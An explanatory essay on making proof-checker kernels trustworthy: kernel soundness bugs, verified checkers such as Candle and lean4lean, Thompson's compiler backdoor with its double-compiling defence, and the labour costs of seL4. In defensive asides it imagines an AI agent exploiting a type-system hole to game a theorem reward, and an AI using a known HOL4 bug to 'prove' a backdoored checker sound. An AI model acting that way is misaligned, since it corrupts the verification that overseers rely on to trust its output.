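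De Moura's other argument is about hostile proofs. The July attack sent a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the checks in the rest of Lean, and some users wanted to forbid this. De Moura objects that an attacker could also edit stored files or change the computer's memory, so the kernel must reject bad definitions itself, in a separate process. This is a serious objection to the LCF design, because in HOL Light the code that builds a proof runs in the same process as the kernel, and only the programming language keeps them apart. Paulson considers cheating impossible under this arrangement, but OCaml, in which Harrison wrote HOL Light, includes a function that overrides the type system. A Hacker News commenter notes that even Rust's type system has a hole that safe code can use. An AI agent rewarded for producing theorems might well use such a hole.

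A system can store proofs and still have a small kernel, though both sides tend to treat stored proofs and large kernels as going together. Metamath stores every proof in full, and its checker is tiny. HOL-style systems can also record their steps. A cautious builder can therefore follow Paulson on the logic and de Moura on isolation by writing a small checker that reads finished proofs from a file and runs no code from the proof's author.

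Lean's developers are moving some way in this direction. De Moura reports that Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels, partly to make their specification easier to verify. Another thread in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* discusses letting an author replace an inductive type with an ordinary definition, provided the kernel can confirm that the replacement has the same induction principle and computes the same way. For example, the natural numbers could be defined as lists of a dummy element, with each number represented by a list of that length.

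### Mistakes in kernels that people wrote

A small kernel can still contain mistakes. Many involve bound variables, such as the y in "there is a y different from x". If a program replaces x with y without first renaming the bound y, it produces "there is a y different from y", which is false. Even Paulson, who had been writing proof assistants for most of his career, made a mistake with bound variables. De Bruijn replaced the names with numbers that count how far away each variable's binder is. This makes renaming unnecessary, but the program has to adjust the numbers whenever it moves an expression, and programmers get that wrong too.

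Definitions can also introduce a contradiction, even in a logic with very few rules. Suppose an author defines a constant c as "type A has exactly one element", where A is an unspecified type. The rule INST_TYPE allows any type to be substituted for A. Then c is true when A is a type with one element and false when A is the type of truth values, so true equals false. HOL Light prevents this by rejecting any definition that mentions an unspecified type absent from the constant's own type. The check takes a line or two of code, and someone writing a kernel from a list of the ten rules could easily leave it out.

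Isabelle's developers missed a subtler version. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed in 2015 that a user could declare a constant c, define a type whose elements were "true" and c, and then define c to mean that this type has two different elements. If c is true, the type has one element, so c is false. If c is false, the type has two, so c is true. Isabelle accepted each definition because it did not check for circles that ran through both constants and types. Isabelle was a widely used system with an LCF kernel, and many experts had worked on it for years.

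Paulson concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs, though fewer than some other systems. He recommends that anyone mainly concerned with soundness use HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a version of HOL Light whose code has been proved correct. He attributes a number of Rocq's soundness bugs to how its kernel handles pattern matching in recursive functions. Lean's kernel does less of this work because the untrusted part of Lean translates most recursive functions into the basic induction principles before the kernel receives them.

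Features of the programming language can also introduce flaws that a careful author misses. *Implementation diary* (2026) describes a tiny checker for elementary arithmetic written in Python, where anyone can create a variant of an existing kind of object and redefine what "equal" means for it. An AI reviewer found that a formula forged this way could get past the checker, which now accepts only objects of the exact original kinds. Reading proofs from a text file would largely avoid this problem, since a text file cannot change how the checker tests equality.

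### What one person can write and review

In an older article on formal proof, Hales put the rate of undetected bugs in commercial software at about one per hundred lines. At that rate, HOL Light's 500-line kernel would contain five bugs and a 5,000-line Lean checker would contain fifty. Both figures are probably too high, since experts read kernels far more closely than commercial software, and few bugs would make a false statement provable. But the Lean checker may well have more than ten times as many bugs as HOL Light's kernel, because every feature of its richer logic has to work with all the others.

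A competent programmer who has never seen Metamath could write a checker for it in days, working almost entirely from the five steps above, and reread all of it in an afternoon. A HOL Light-style kernel requires more knowledge, mainly about bound variables and definitions, but one person can still compare every line with a page of rules. Such a kernel is about the limit of what one person can review in full.

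One person can also write a checker for Lean's logic, as Chris Bailey did with nanoda and Mario Carneiro with lean4lean. Both are experts, yet both programs had soundness bugs. Nobody can reread a few thousand lines of interacting code and be confident that nothing is missing, so such a checker needs other reviewers, a second implementation or a proof of correctness.

The checker also needs to be fast. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026. De Moura says that current external checkers cannot handle the largest Lean projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. A checker without nanoda's optimisations would take longer, but each optimisation adds code to review.

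A drawback of a simpler logic is that most new proofs are written in Lean. Paulson thinks this matters less than it used to, because AI can easily translate well-structured proofs from one proof assistant to another. A person would still have to read the translated statement and all its definitions in the new logic.

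## Proving the checker itself correct

Besides reading a checker's code, people can prove a theorem about it. They usually aim to prove soundness, which means that every statement the checker accepts is true in a mathematical model of its logic. A model assigns each type a collection of objects and each expression a value, so every statement is either true or false in the model.

### From the rules to the machine code

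A complete proof has five stages:

1. Define the syntax, so that the checker's expressions become mathematical objects that theorems can mention.
2. Define the semantics, which is the value each expression has in a model.
3. Prove that each inference rule leads from true statements only to true statements.
4. Prove that the program follows the rules, even where it takes shortcuts for speed.
5. Extend the result to the machine code, since that is what the computer runs.

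For a small logic, most of stage 3 is easy. HOL Light's rule EQ_MP takes p = q and p and gives q. If p = q is true in a model, p and q have the same truth value, so q is true whenever p is. Once someone has made a similar argument for each of the ten rules, they know that no proof, however long, can end in a false statement.

Definitions take more work. At stage 3, the proof has to give each new constant a value in the model. Without HOL Light's check for unspecified types in definitions, a constant could be both true and false. No value fits such a constant, so someone who left out the check would find out at this stage.

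In 2006, John Harrison published a soundness proof for HOL Light's kernel, carried out in HOL Light itself. The proof did not cover definitions. *Metamath Zero* (2019) points out that Harrison also translated the kernel's OCaml code into mathematical definitions without proving that the two agree, and that he did not verify OCaml. Leaving OCaml unverified was a real weakness because its strings were editable. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) explains that a program could use this to change a theorem after the kernel had approved it.

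### Why every such proof assumes something more

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what a proof assistant can prove about its own logic. If a system with explicit axioms is consistent and can express ordinary arithmetic, it cannot prove its own consistency. A proof that the checker is sound would also prove consistency, because a sound checker never accepts 0 = 1, which is false in every model.

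*HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) describes two ways Harrison worked around this. In one proof he left the axiom of infinity out of the logic he was checking. In the other he kept it, but added an axiom to HOL Light stating that a very large universe of sets exists. Benzmüller and Kirchner followed the same plan in Isabelle for the core of higher-order logic. They stopped at stage 3, but worked out where the additional assumption becomes necessary.

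Without the axiom of infinity, a tiny model is enough. It has one individual, two truth values, and every function on these. There are four functions from truth values to truth values, 16 functions from those four to truth values, and a finite number at each later step. A computer could in principle evaluate any statement by checking every case.

The axiom of infinity rules out all such models. In the form that Benzmüller and Kirchner use, it states that some function on the individuals gives different outputs for different inputs, yet never outputs at least one individual. Adding 1 to a natural number is such a function, because it never gives 0. No finite collection has such a function, so the model needs infinitely many individuals, all sets of individuals, all sets of those sets, and so on. Higher-order logic can construct each of these collections, but the model requires a single type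 large enough to hold them all, and higher-order logic cannot prove that one exists.

Isabelle can prove on its own that a weaker way of requiring infinitely many individuals is consistent. This version assumes, in separate statements, that there is at least one individual, at least two, at least three, and so on. Each proof uses only finitely many of these statements, and a large enough finite model makes those true.

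By mathematicians' standards, the additional assumption is modest. Every type in Benzmüller and Kirchner's model lies within finitely many steps of the natural numbers, where each step takes all the subsets of what came before. They note that even Zermelo set theory, which is weaker than standard set theory, is strong enough for this. Lean's logic needs stronger assumptions. Mario Carneiro's 2019 consistency proof for an earlier version of Lean assumes standard set theory plus any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are very large infinite sets.

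Every soundness theorem depends on a condition that nobody can fully remove. Someone could prove the condition in a stronger system, but that system's soundness would need a still stronger assumption. For higher-order logic, this should be a minor concern, because a contradiction in set theory would undermine much of mathematics along with the checker, and programming mistakes are far more common.

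### Candle

The developers of Candle, a version of HOL Light, completed all five stages. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, their theorem guarantees that every fact the running machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. They proved it in HOL4, another member of the HOL family.

The work took most of a decade. *Steps towards Verified Implementations of HOL Light* (Myreen, Owens and Kumar, 2013) reported verified versions of each kernel function. The team still had to extend Harrison's soundness proof and show that the programming language prevents other code from creating theorems. Members of the team then worked with Rob Arthan to extend the soundness proof to definitions. *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2022) presented the finished system. Ramana Kumar, who worked on both papers, later found the Lean kernel bug of July 2026.

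The developers use CakeML, a dialect of the programming language ML with a verified compiler, to get from logic to machine code. They write a function in HOL4, and a tool translates it into CakeML and produces a proof that the two versions agree. The compiler then turns the CakeML program into machine code, again with a proof that the two agree.

*Dandelion* (2022), which checks approximations of mathematical functions, also uses these tools, because a single multiplication inside HOL4 could take up to six hours. The resulting program receives its data through an unverified parser, so the proof does not guarantee that the input is read correctly.

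Candle's theorem covers the entire interactive system, including the compiler that runs inside it whenever a user enters code. This largely answers the objection that HOL Light runs a proof author's code in the same process as its kernel. *Developments in Formal Proofs* credits the CakeML team with closing two loopholes in OCaml: editable strings and a function that overrides the type system.

The theorem assumes that a large enough universe of sets exists. Abrahamsson and colleagues state this as an explicit condition instead of adding an axiom to HOL4. Users also have to trust the mathematical description of the processor, the hardware, HOL4, and a small amount of C code that connects Candle to the operating system.

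The guarantee also applies only to what Candle prints through a special channel that the kernel controls. The function `Kernel.print_thm` uses this channel to print a theorem with its logical context. By default, this output goes to the same screen as everything else, so a malicious script could print ordinary text that looks like a theorem. A user can send the channel's output elsewhere by editing a C file and rebuilding the system.

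### Milawa

Jared Davis built Milawa, the subject of his 2009 doctoral thesis at the University of Texas, starting from a checker simple enough for a person to inspect. This checker, A, verifies a proof that a more powerful checker, B, is correct. B then does the same for C, and so on. The later checkers accept bigger steps, so proofs become shorter.

Here "correct" means that A could prove anything B accepts, though at greater length. Gödel's theorem allows such a proof because the proof does not establish that A itself is sound. People still have to judge that by reading A and thinking about its logic. This arrangement suits people building by hand because the checker can become more capable without adding to the code they have to read.

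Davis's original chain stopped at a Lisp-like programming language, so users also had to trust whatever program ran that language. Magnus Myreen later built Jitawa, a program that runs Milawa, and verified it in HOL4. *Michael John Caldwell Gordon* (2018), a memoir of the computer scientist Mike Gordon, describes a method Myreen had already developed for reasoning directly about machine code. For each machine instruction, Myreen stated only which parts of the computer's state it changes. A decompiler combined these descriptions into a mathematical function, and HOL4 automatically proved that the function matched the code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced the code. Myreen used this method to create verified Lisp interpreters in three machine languages.

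### MetaRocq and lean4lean

Lean's and Rocq's richer logic makes every stage harder. Bruno Barras and Benjamin Werner made an early attempt for Rocq in 1997. The current project, MetaRocq (formerly MetaCoq), had nine authors on its main paper in 2020 and was still publishing major results in 2025. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) lists a specification of Rocq's type theory and a type checker that is both correct and complete. A complete checker accepts everything the rules allow, which correctness alone doesn't guarantee, because a checker that rejected every proof would also be correct.

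MetaRocq's theorem shows that the checker follows the rules, while Candle's also shows that the rules are true in a model. The MetaRocq team assumes that calculation with well-typed expressions always finishes, which is a strong enough assumption that Gödel's limit on a system proving its own consistency applies. They also assume, without proof, that Rocq's test for safe recursive functions is correct, even though that test has had soundness bugs. Their checker cannot yet handle Rocq's whole standard library because it lacks two features that the library uses.

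The team has verified erasure, a step toward running code that removes types and proofs and leaves an untyped program. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) explains that translating this program into a typed language such as OCaml requires further steps. OCaml's type system is weaker than Rocq's, so the translation sometimes has to override it.

Carneiro worked in the opposite order with lean4lean. He first wrote a complete checker for Lean, closely following the C++ kernel, and left most of the proofs for later. The checker is fast enough for everyday use. On one laptop it checked mathlib and the libraries beneath it in 59 minutes, while the C++ kernel took 45. By the first version of his paper, *Lean4Lean* (2024), Carneiro had defined the typing rules and proved some basic facts about them, but had not yet verified the checker's main functions.

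Carneiro had verified the main body of the checker by 2026, according to his revised *Lean4Lean*. This means, for example, that if the program reports that two expressions are equal, they are equal under the rules. He could not prove that the checker always finishes, because Lean's calculations sometimes go on forever. The program therefore gives up after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions, a limit high enough to check all of mathlib.

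Several parts of the proof are still missing:

- **Inductive types.** The program handles them, including nested ones, but Carneiro has not finished specifying what an inductive definition should produce. Until he does, there is nothing to verify the code against.
- **Adding definitions.** The proof applies to a fixed collection of definitions and theorems. Carneiro considers this the most significant gap, since nobody can use a kernel without adding to the collection.
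- **Unique typing.** The proof needs some form of the claim that an expression has only one type, apart from types that are equal by calculation. Carneiro thought he had proved this in his 2019 thesis, but one of the technical steps turned out to be wrong. The consistency argument has another route, so this error does not affect it.
- **Consistency.** The 2019 argument does not directly apply to the current version of Lean, partly because nested inductive types are now in the kernel.

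The completed proofs did not protect lean4lean from the July 2026 bug in nested inductive types, but Carneiro's work exposed a different soundness bug in Lean itself. While trying to verify a shortcut, he examined how Lean determines whether an expression contains unbound variables. Lean reads a 20-bit number stored with the expression instead of searching the whole expression. If the number was too large to fit, the code printed an error and continued with zero, which means the expression has no unbound variables. Universe expressions had a similar bug. Using one nested 2^24 (about 17 million) levels deep, Carneiro could make Lean overlook a variable and treat two different universes as equal.

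Lean's developers have made the program stop when this happens. But the correctness proof still relies on an assumption about the stored number that Carneiro calls unsound. Anything can be proved from a false assumption, so he will have to replace it before the proof is finished.

Lean4lean also has no proof at stage 5. The string bug that Trail of Bits found in Lean shows why that matters. When a program requested a one-byte slice from a very distant position in a string, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string. Any proof based on the definition would have been correct for the source code but would not have held for the compiled program. Some Lean tactics run compiled code as part of a proof. Carneiro avoids part of this problem by not allowing that, but Lean's compiler still produces lean4lean itself.

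### Using one proof assistant to verify another

Candle's proof relies on HOL4, an LCF-style system whose own kernel could have bugs. Using two separate systems is still much better than having one system check a proof of its own correctness, which *Metamath Zero* describes as a type of circular proof. If a bug makes every statement provable in a checker, then "this checker is sound" is provable too, and the checker will accept a proof of it from anyone who knows about the bug.

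A bug in HOL4 does not put a bug in Candle. Candle's theorem would be false only if its developers had made a mistake in Candle and a HOL4 bug had let them "prove" it was not there. People seldom hit a soundness bug by accident, and this one would have to affect the part of the proof that covers the mistake. If someone found a bug in HOL4, the developers could fix it and rerun the proof.

This argument assumes that whoever wrote the proof was honest. An AI system that knew of a HOL4 bug could write a checker with a back door and then use the bug to prove the checker sound. Normally it does not matter who wrote a proof if a kernel has checked it, but here the kernel's own reliability is in question. People who want to keep AI out of the trusted base should therefore prefer a correctness proof that people wrote, or record an AI-written proof in full and run it through a small, separately written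 checker. Candle has an advantage because its developers presented it in 2022, when AI systems could have contributed little to such a proof.

HOL4 and Candle use almost the same logic, so a contradiction in higher-order logic would affect both. The correctness theorem also has its own specification, which includes the semantics of the logic and the description of the processor. If either is wrong, the theorem may be true without guaranteeing what users think it does, so people have to read those definitions to check that they are right.

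Lean4lean is closer to the circular case. Carneiro modelled the program on Lean's C++ kernel, and the same kernel checks the proofs he writes about it in Lean. Even a finished proof would be weaker evidence than Candle's unless someone also checked it with an unrelated program. The attempt is still worthwhile because a failed proof can lead to a bug that people can confirm without trusting Lean, as happened with the 20-bit number.

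## Securing the compiler, operating system and hardware under the checker

A person can read a checker's source code line by line, and can even prove it correct, but a computer runs the compiled program, which can behave in ways the source doesn't show. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) described a compiler that secretly changes certain programs as it compiles them, although the compiler's own source code looks clean.

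The trick works because programmers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles, so each version compiles the next. Thompson began with a harmless example. A C compiler has to translate `\v`, the symbol for a vertical tab, into the number 11. A programmer writes 11 in the compiler's source once and compiles it. The new compiler can translate `\v`, so the programmer can then replace 11 in the source with `\v`. The number is no longer in the source, but it remains in the compiled program, which inserts it into every later version.

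A hidden change can survive in the same way. Thompson's compiler contained two hidden changes. One detected the Unix login program and made it accept a password that he knew. The other detected the compiler's own source and put both changes back in. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source, and the corrupted compiler would still add them to every new compiler it built from the clean source.

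The obvious target in a proof checker is the code that reports the verdict, such as the exit commands that Philipp's project swapped in its test.

### Comparing two compilers

Henry Spencer suggested a test for such changes in a short 1998 post, and Wheeler (2009) worked out the details in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Suppose A is the suspect compiler, which its developers built by having it compile its own source, and T is an unrelated compiler for the same language.

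1. Compile A's source with A and confirm that the result is identical to A. This shows that the tester has the right source, settings and libraries, but a corrupted compiler passes it too.
2. Compile A's source with T, and call the result B. Its machine code differs from A's because T generates code in its own way, but B should behave as the source specifies.
3. Compile A's source with B, and call the result C.
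4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A matches its source, A and B are two versions of the same program and must produce the same output from the same input, so C is identical to A. If A contains a change that isn't in its source, B lacks the change and C differs from A. When a different compiler produced A, the tester compiles that compiler's source in step 2.

Wheeler used an automated prover to show that a match means A corresponds to its source, under assumptions that include these:

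- Nothing in T, the computer, the operating system or the comparison tool interferes with the result. T can be slow, or even malicious towards other programs.
- T handles every language feature in the source the way the source requires, including non-standard ones.
- The compiler that the source describes always produces the same output from the same input. Time stamps and random numbers can break this.

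Wheeler argues that two compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same self-copying change by accident, because such a change takes clever programming. He is responding to a possible objection based on an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. An attacker could put the same change in both compilers, but would have to know in advance which compiler the tester would use. The tester can also write a private one, since T only has to compile a single program. This defence is weaker if AI models from one family wrote much of both compilers, because it would be hard to call the two unrelated.

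The method detected a Lisp compiler that was known to be corrupted. The first comparison for GCC, a free C compiler, failed because of a harmless quirk in its build process. The build copied one library from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding it, so the finished program mixed the output of two compilers. This took a long time to find, but after Wheeler corrected the build, the two programs matched exactly.

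A match doesn't show that the source is harmless or AI-free. If an AI system wrote part of GCC's source, the clean copy contains that part too, and GCC is far too large for one person to read. An attacker might also add malicious code to the source of one release and remove it from the next, so that only the compiled program remains corrupted. Testers have to repeat the comparison for every release to catch this.

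### Building up from a few hundred bytes

Another defence is to build the compiler without using an existing one. Linux distributions usually start from compiled programs that everyone takes on trust. These total about 250 MB, according to the manual for the Guix distribution. In 2023, Guix's developers replaced most of them with a 357-byte program (*The Full-Source Bootstrap*, 2023).

The program, called hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes out the corresponding bytes, ignoring comments. One line of its own source is `58 # POP_EAX`, in which 58 is a processor instruction and the rest is a note for the reader. A patient person can look up all 357 bytes in the processor's manual. The later stages are:

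1. hex0 builds a series of slightly more capable tools, ending with M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple form of C.
2. M2-Planet builds GNU Mes, an interpreter for the language Scheme written in about 5,000 lines of simple C. Mes runs a fuller C compiler, which is written in Scheme.
3. That compiler builds a version of TinyCC, a small C compiler.
4. TinyCC builds GCC 2.95.3, which leads to GCC 4.9.4 and eventually to the rest of Guix's more than 22,000 packages.

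GCC 2.95.3 is more than twenty years old, so no AI system wrote any of it. Guix's version of Mes is from 2023, when AI coding tools already existed, but one person can read its 5,000 lines. Someone writing a small checker may not need GCC at all. M2-Planet can compile Mes, so it could presumably also compile a Metamath checker of a few hundred lines written in the same simple C. C does little to prevent memory errors, though, so the programmer would have to be careful.

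The choice of programming language strongly affects how hard a system is to bootstrap. GCC has needed a C++ compiler since 2013, and the GNU C library has needed Python since 2018. Rust is harder still. In January 2026, a developer in NixOS's *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026), a chat channel, said that mrustc, an alternative Rust compiler, could build Rust 1.74, and that people would then have to build about 20 more versions in turn to reach the current one. Anyone who wants to run the Rust checker nanoda on a fully bootstrapped system has to complete all of these builds.

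Guix still relied on a 25 MiB program to run the first builds in 2023. NixOS, another Linux distribution, added a full-source bootstrap on 28 January 2026. A developer in the NixOS channel listed the components that users of this bootstrap still had to trust: the hardware and firmware, a running Linux kernel, the program that carries out the builds, and the seed. According to NixOS, a project called live-bootstrap can remove the need to trust the Linux kernel and the build program. It can start from a tiny operating system kernel written in hex0's notation.

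The main practical problem is the choice of processor. The route works on 32-bit x86, the older form of the instruction set in most PCs. In Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) for January, developers described 64-bit support in Mes as generally poor. The only 64-bit version that could get as far as TinyCC was for RISC-V, an open processor design, and Guix had not yet adopted it. Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) for June show a developer working on a purely 64-bit route because some Linux distributions had disabled 32-bit programs and his MacBook couldn't run them. His version for ARM processors still used some ready-made tools.

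The chain depends on a few maintainers. In *GNU Mes 0.27.1 released*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) counted 53 changes by four people over a year. However, people can keep using a finished chain on old processors without further changes.

### Proofs about the compiled program

A verified compiler deals with Thompson's problem more directly. The CakeML compiler, which Candle's developers used, is a mathematical function defined in HOL4, so HOL4 can prove by ordinary logic exactly which bytes a given program compiles to. Together with the compiler's correctness proof, this theorem guarantees that the bytes behave as the source specifies. CakeML's developers compiled the compiler itself this way, so no older copy of the compiler could pass on a hidden change.

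HOL4 still depends on an ordinary compiler and operating system. In principle, a hidden change to either one could make HOL4 accept a false theorem about CakeML, but the change would have to detect HOL4 and corrupt its reasoning in the right place.

The seL4 team proved that the compiled code of its operating system kernel matches the C source, so users don't have to trust the C compiler. The proof covers only seL4, and someone has to redo it when the code changes. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V as the processor types with this proof. For 64-bit x86, the team has proved only that the source code meets its specification.

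seL4's compilation proof doesn't cover 32-bit x86, the only processor type where the full-source bootstrap is well established. RISC-V looks like the best chance of having both the proof and the bootstrap on one machine. Even there, seL4's proofs rest on assumptions about the hardware. For example, they don't cover how the operating system manages the processor's store of recent memory-address translations. Trustworthy Systems calls including this in the proofs a so far unsolved problem.

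### Two failures below the proofs in 2026

In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation and gave the remaining code to an agent running Claude, because he worried that the agent might give up early if it knew the code was verified (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes.me).

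The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the program more than 105 million times. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but the search turned up two bugs elsewhere:

- The part of lean-zip that reads archive files trusted the size stated in the file. A small file that claimed to be enormous made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
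- Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program, could reserve far too little memory for a very large request and then write past the end of it. This bug affected every version of Lean up to that time, and a fix was still pending when Gopinathan published his account.

The crash does little harm, since a checker that crashes has not accepted anything. The runtime bug is more worrying because a program that writes outside its own memory can then do almost anything. Lean4lean uses the same runtime, so proving its code correct would not rule out such an error. nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime. kirancodes.me compares the result to a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified C compiler, that found no bugs in the verified optimisation stages but some in the unverified front end.

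The other failure was the string bug that made a compiled Lean function disagree with its logical definition. Trail of Bits stresses that the bug was not in the kernel. The false proof worked only because it used `native_decide`, a Lean tactic that relies on compiled code. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report, but the disagreement remained for five days. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

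Users can avoid this kind of error by rejecting any proof that uses such tactics, but they can't avoid the runtime this way, because every compiled Lean program needs it.

### Hardware, and machines from before AI

Thompson warned that a well-installed bug in microcode, the lowest layer of software inside a processor, would be almost impossible to detect. Wheeler notes that microcode and a computer's start-up code are still software, so the double-compiling test can cover them if the tester has their source code. He thinks the test could be extended to chips too, but the tester would need a way to decide whether two chips are the same, perhaps with an electron microscope. Manufacturers often keep the final layout secret even from the chip's designers, and a successful test would cover only the one chip examined. It is much cheaper to check the same proof on processors from different makers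 and years and compare the results.

Wheeler argues that a compiler is unlikely to contain a hidden change aimed at a program written after the compiler was released. A compiler from 2015 should therefore be safe to use on a checker written today, and it contains no AI-written code. This depends on the copy being genuine. Wheeler recommends using original discs that have been kept protected, or comparing several copies from separate owners. A single download from an online archive is weaker evidence, since someone could have altered the file.

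The most obvious drawback of an old operating system is that it lacks recent security fixes. Anyone can look up its flaws, so it should stay off the network. The proof still has to come from outside, possibly from an AI system, and a malicious file could exploit a flaw in the software that reads it. A plain text file on a write-once disc leaves fewer opportunities for this than a USB stick.

Old systems also lack drivers for new hardware. One developer in Guix's January log had added newer drivers and security features to Linux 2.4, a kernel from 2001, so that it would run on more machines. But somebody has to write all such new code without AI or read it in full. The alternative is to keep using old computers, which eventually wear out.

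A proof checker can be useful even on a slow computer. Lean4lean took about an hour on a laptop to check all of mathlib. An old desktop computer with enough memory might take several times as long, which is tolerable for an important result. But nanoda's current source would probably not compile with an old version of Rust, so users would need an older version of nanoda or a different checker.

A builder can avoid much of this delay by using the old compiler to produce a version of the checker for a current machine. A compiler from 2015 can generate code for 64-bit x86 processors. The current machine's operating system may contain AI-written code, but the builder can repeat the most important checks on the old machine. If the two machines give different results for a proof, nobody should rely on that proof until someone has found out why.

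## What building by hand costs in human labour

Building a verifier by hand mainly takes the time of skilled people. The best records of this labour come from seL4, an operating system kernel whose developers proved its code correct in Isabelle. They finished the first proof in 2009, long before AI systems could have helped, so their figures show what people can do alone. Published totals range from 11 to 25 person-years, mainly because they include different parts of the work.

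### Where seL4's person-years went

The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code when the team finished the proof, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. The proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and left out the start-up code. It ran to 200,000 lines, which would make a stack of paper about half a metre high. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, break the labour down as follows:

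| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design and a prototype in the language Haskell | 2 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| Proof tools, libraries and a mathematical model of C | 9 |
| Formal specification and formal version of the design | 0.5 |
| Proof that the design meets the specification | 8 |
| Proof that the C code matches the design | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

The specification describes what each operation does, and the design describes how. Proving that the two agree took the most effort, and about 80% of that effort went into invariants, which are facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does, such as that a list of programs waiting to run never loops back on itself. The team had to prove each invariant for the whole kernel, because code in a distant part might break it.

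The totals in circulation fit together like this:

- 11 person-years covers only the two proofs about seL4.
- About 12 adds the specification and the formal design.
- About 20 adds the tools and libraries.
- 22.7 adds the work of designing and writing the kernel.
- About 25 also includes exploratory work and models that the team never used, as Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, explains.

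People have also misread the largest figure. An article once claimed that development like seL4's takes 25 times as much labour as writing a system without any testing. Toby (2015), a team member, wrote on the project's mailing list that he could see how someone might reach that conclusion, since people often quoted 25 person-years for seL4 and a simple kernel might take one. He recommended the 2014 paper as the authoritative source. It cites a standard estimating tool that puts an ordinary kernel of seL4's size at 4 person-years. On that basis, verified development took between five and six times as much labour as ordinary development.

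The team expects that a similar kernel would now take 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof. Klein estimates 8 to 10, assuming the same people do the work. Both forecasts are by experts who would start with their own tools. A new team would have to learn those tools first, and a team that couldn't use them would need closer to the original effort.

These totals exclude the decades other people had already spent on Isabelle. They also exclude seL4's later proofs, which took another 8.5 person-years: 4.1 for security, 2 for the compiled code, 2 for a model of how to configure systems that run on seL4, and 0.4 for an optimisation. Most of the security work, 3.4 person-years, went into proving that a program cannot learn another program's secrets. The team estimates that this proof would have taken at least 20 person-years if they had worked directly on the C code instead of the specification.

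The line counts vary too. *Experience Report* (Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2009) gives more than 150,000 lines of proof, while most other accounts give 200,000. *seL4* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) explains most of the difference. The two main proofs total 165,000 lines, and the 200,000 figure also includes libraries and machine-generated proofs.

Dollar costs are a less reliable measure. The 2014 paper's $362 per line of C implies about $139,000 per person-year, while Klein's earlier figure of $700 per line implies about $244,000. One of the team's early papers also misprinted the usual cost of high-level security certification as $10,000 per line instead of $1,000.

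The seL4 project can also be used to check Hales's estimate that commercial software has about one undetected bug per hundred lines. Testing and student projects found 16 bugs in seL4's C code before the proof work began in earnest, and the proof work exposed 144 more. The total is nearly two per hundred lines, although the programmers were working from a very precise design. Many of the bugs were simple typing mistakes, and some would have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

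### Other proofs that people wrote without AI

CompCert is a C compiler written and proved correct in Coq, according to Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*. It had taken 4 person-years by 2011, according to Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011). The Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* gives 6 person-years as of 2018, when CompCert had about twice as many lines.

Labour figures for most other large projects are hard to find. In *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, Bernstein (2025) notes that authors usually report how many lines a proof has, but much less often how long it took.

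| Project | What people proved | Lines | Labour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2011 | A C compiler preserves the meaning of programs | 50,000 | 4 person-years | Leroy |
| CompCert, 2018 | The same | About 100,000 | 6 person-years | Hasp Project |
| CakeML | An ML compiler does the same | Unknown | Unknown | |
| Flyspeck | The Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres | Unknown | Unknown | |
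| Four colour theorem | Four colours are enough for any map | About 60,000 | Unknown | Trustworthy Systems |
| Odd order theorem | A basic result about finite groups | More than 150,000 | Unknown; 15 authors | Bernstein |

The seL4 and CompCert teams produced between 10,000 and 17,000 lines per person-year, including their tools. At that rate, the four colour proof would have taken 4 to 6 person-years and the odd order proof 9 to 15. These are rough guesses, because a line in one proof assistant can do much more than a line in another.

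Avigad recounts in *The Mechanization of Mathematics* that Hales started Flyspeck because reviewers could not vouch for the computer code behind his proof of the Kepler conjecture. In 2005 Hales expected the formal proof to take about seven more years. He and his colleagues finished it in 2014, about two years later than he had expected.

Bernstein quotes a 2008 rule of thumb from Hales that turning one textbook page of ordinary mathematics into a machine-checkable proof takes one person a week, or costs $150 at an outsourced wage. In 2014, Jeremy Avigad and John Harrison thought that an expert could manage half a page to a page in a long, uninterrupted day under ideal conditions.

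The original proof of the odd order theorem fills 255 pages. By Hales's rule, formalising it would take 255 weeks, or about five and a half person-years, well below the estimate from its length in lines. A likely reason is that a research paper assumes much background that the team first had to formalise. As a beginner, Bernstein needed only a few weeks per paper to write computer-checked proofs for four of his own papers, but he estimates that adding the missing background for two others to a library would take a few months each. One of his proofs has 9,951 lines and would have taken about a year at seL4's rate, which supports his view that line counts are misleading.

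### Why the checker costs so much less

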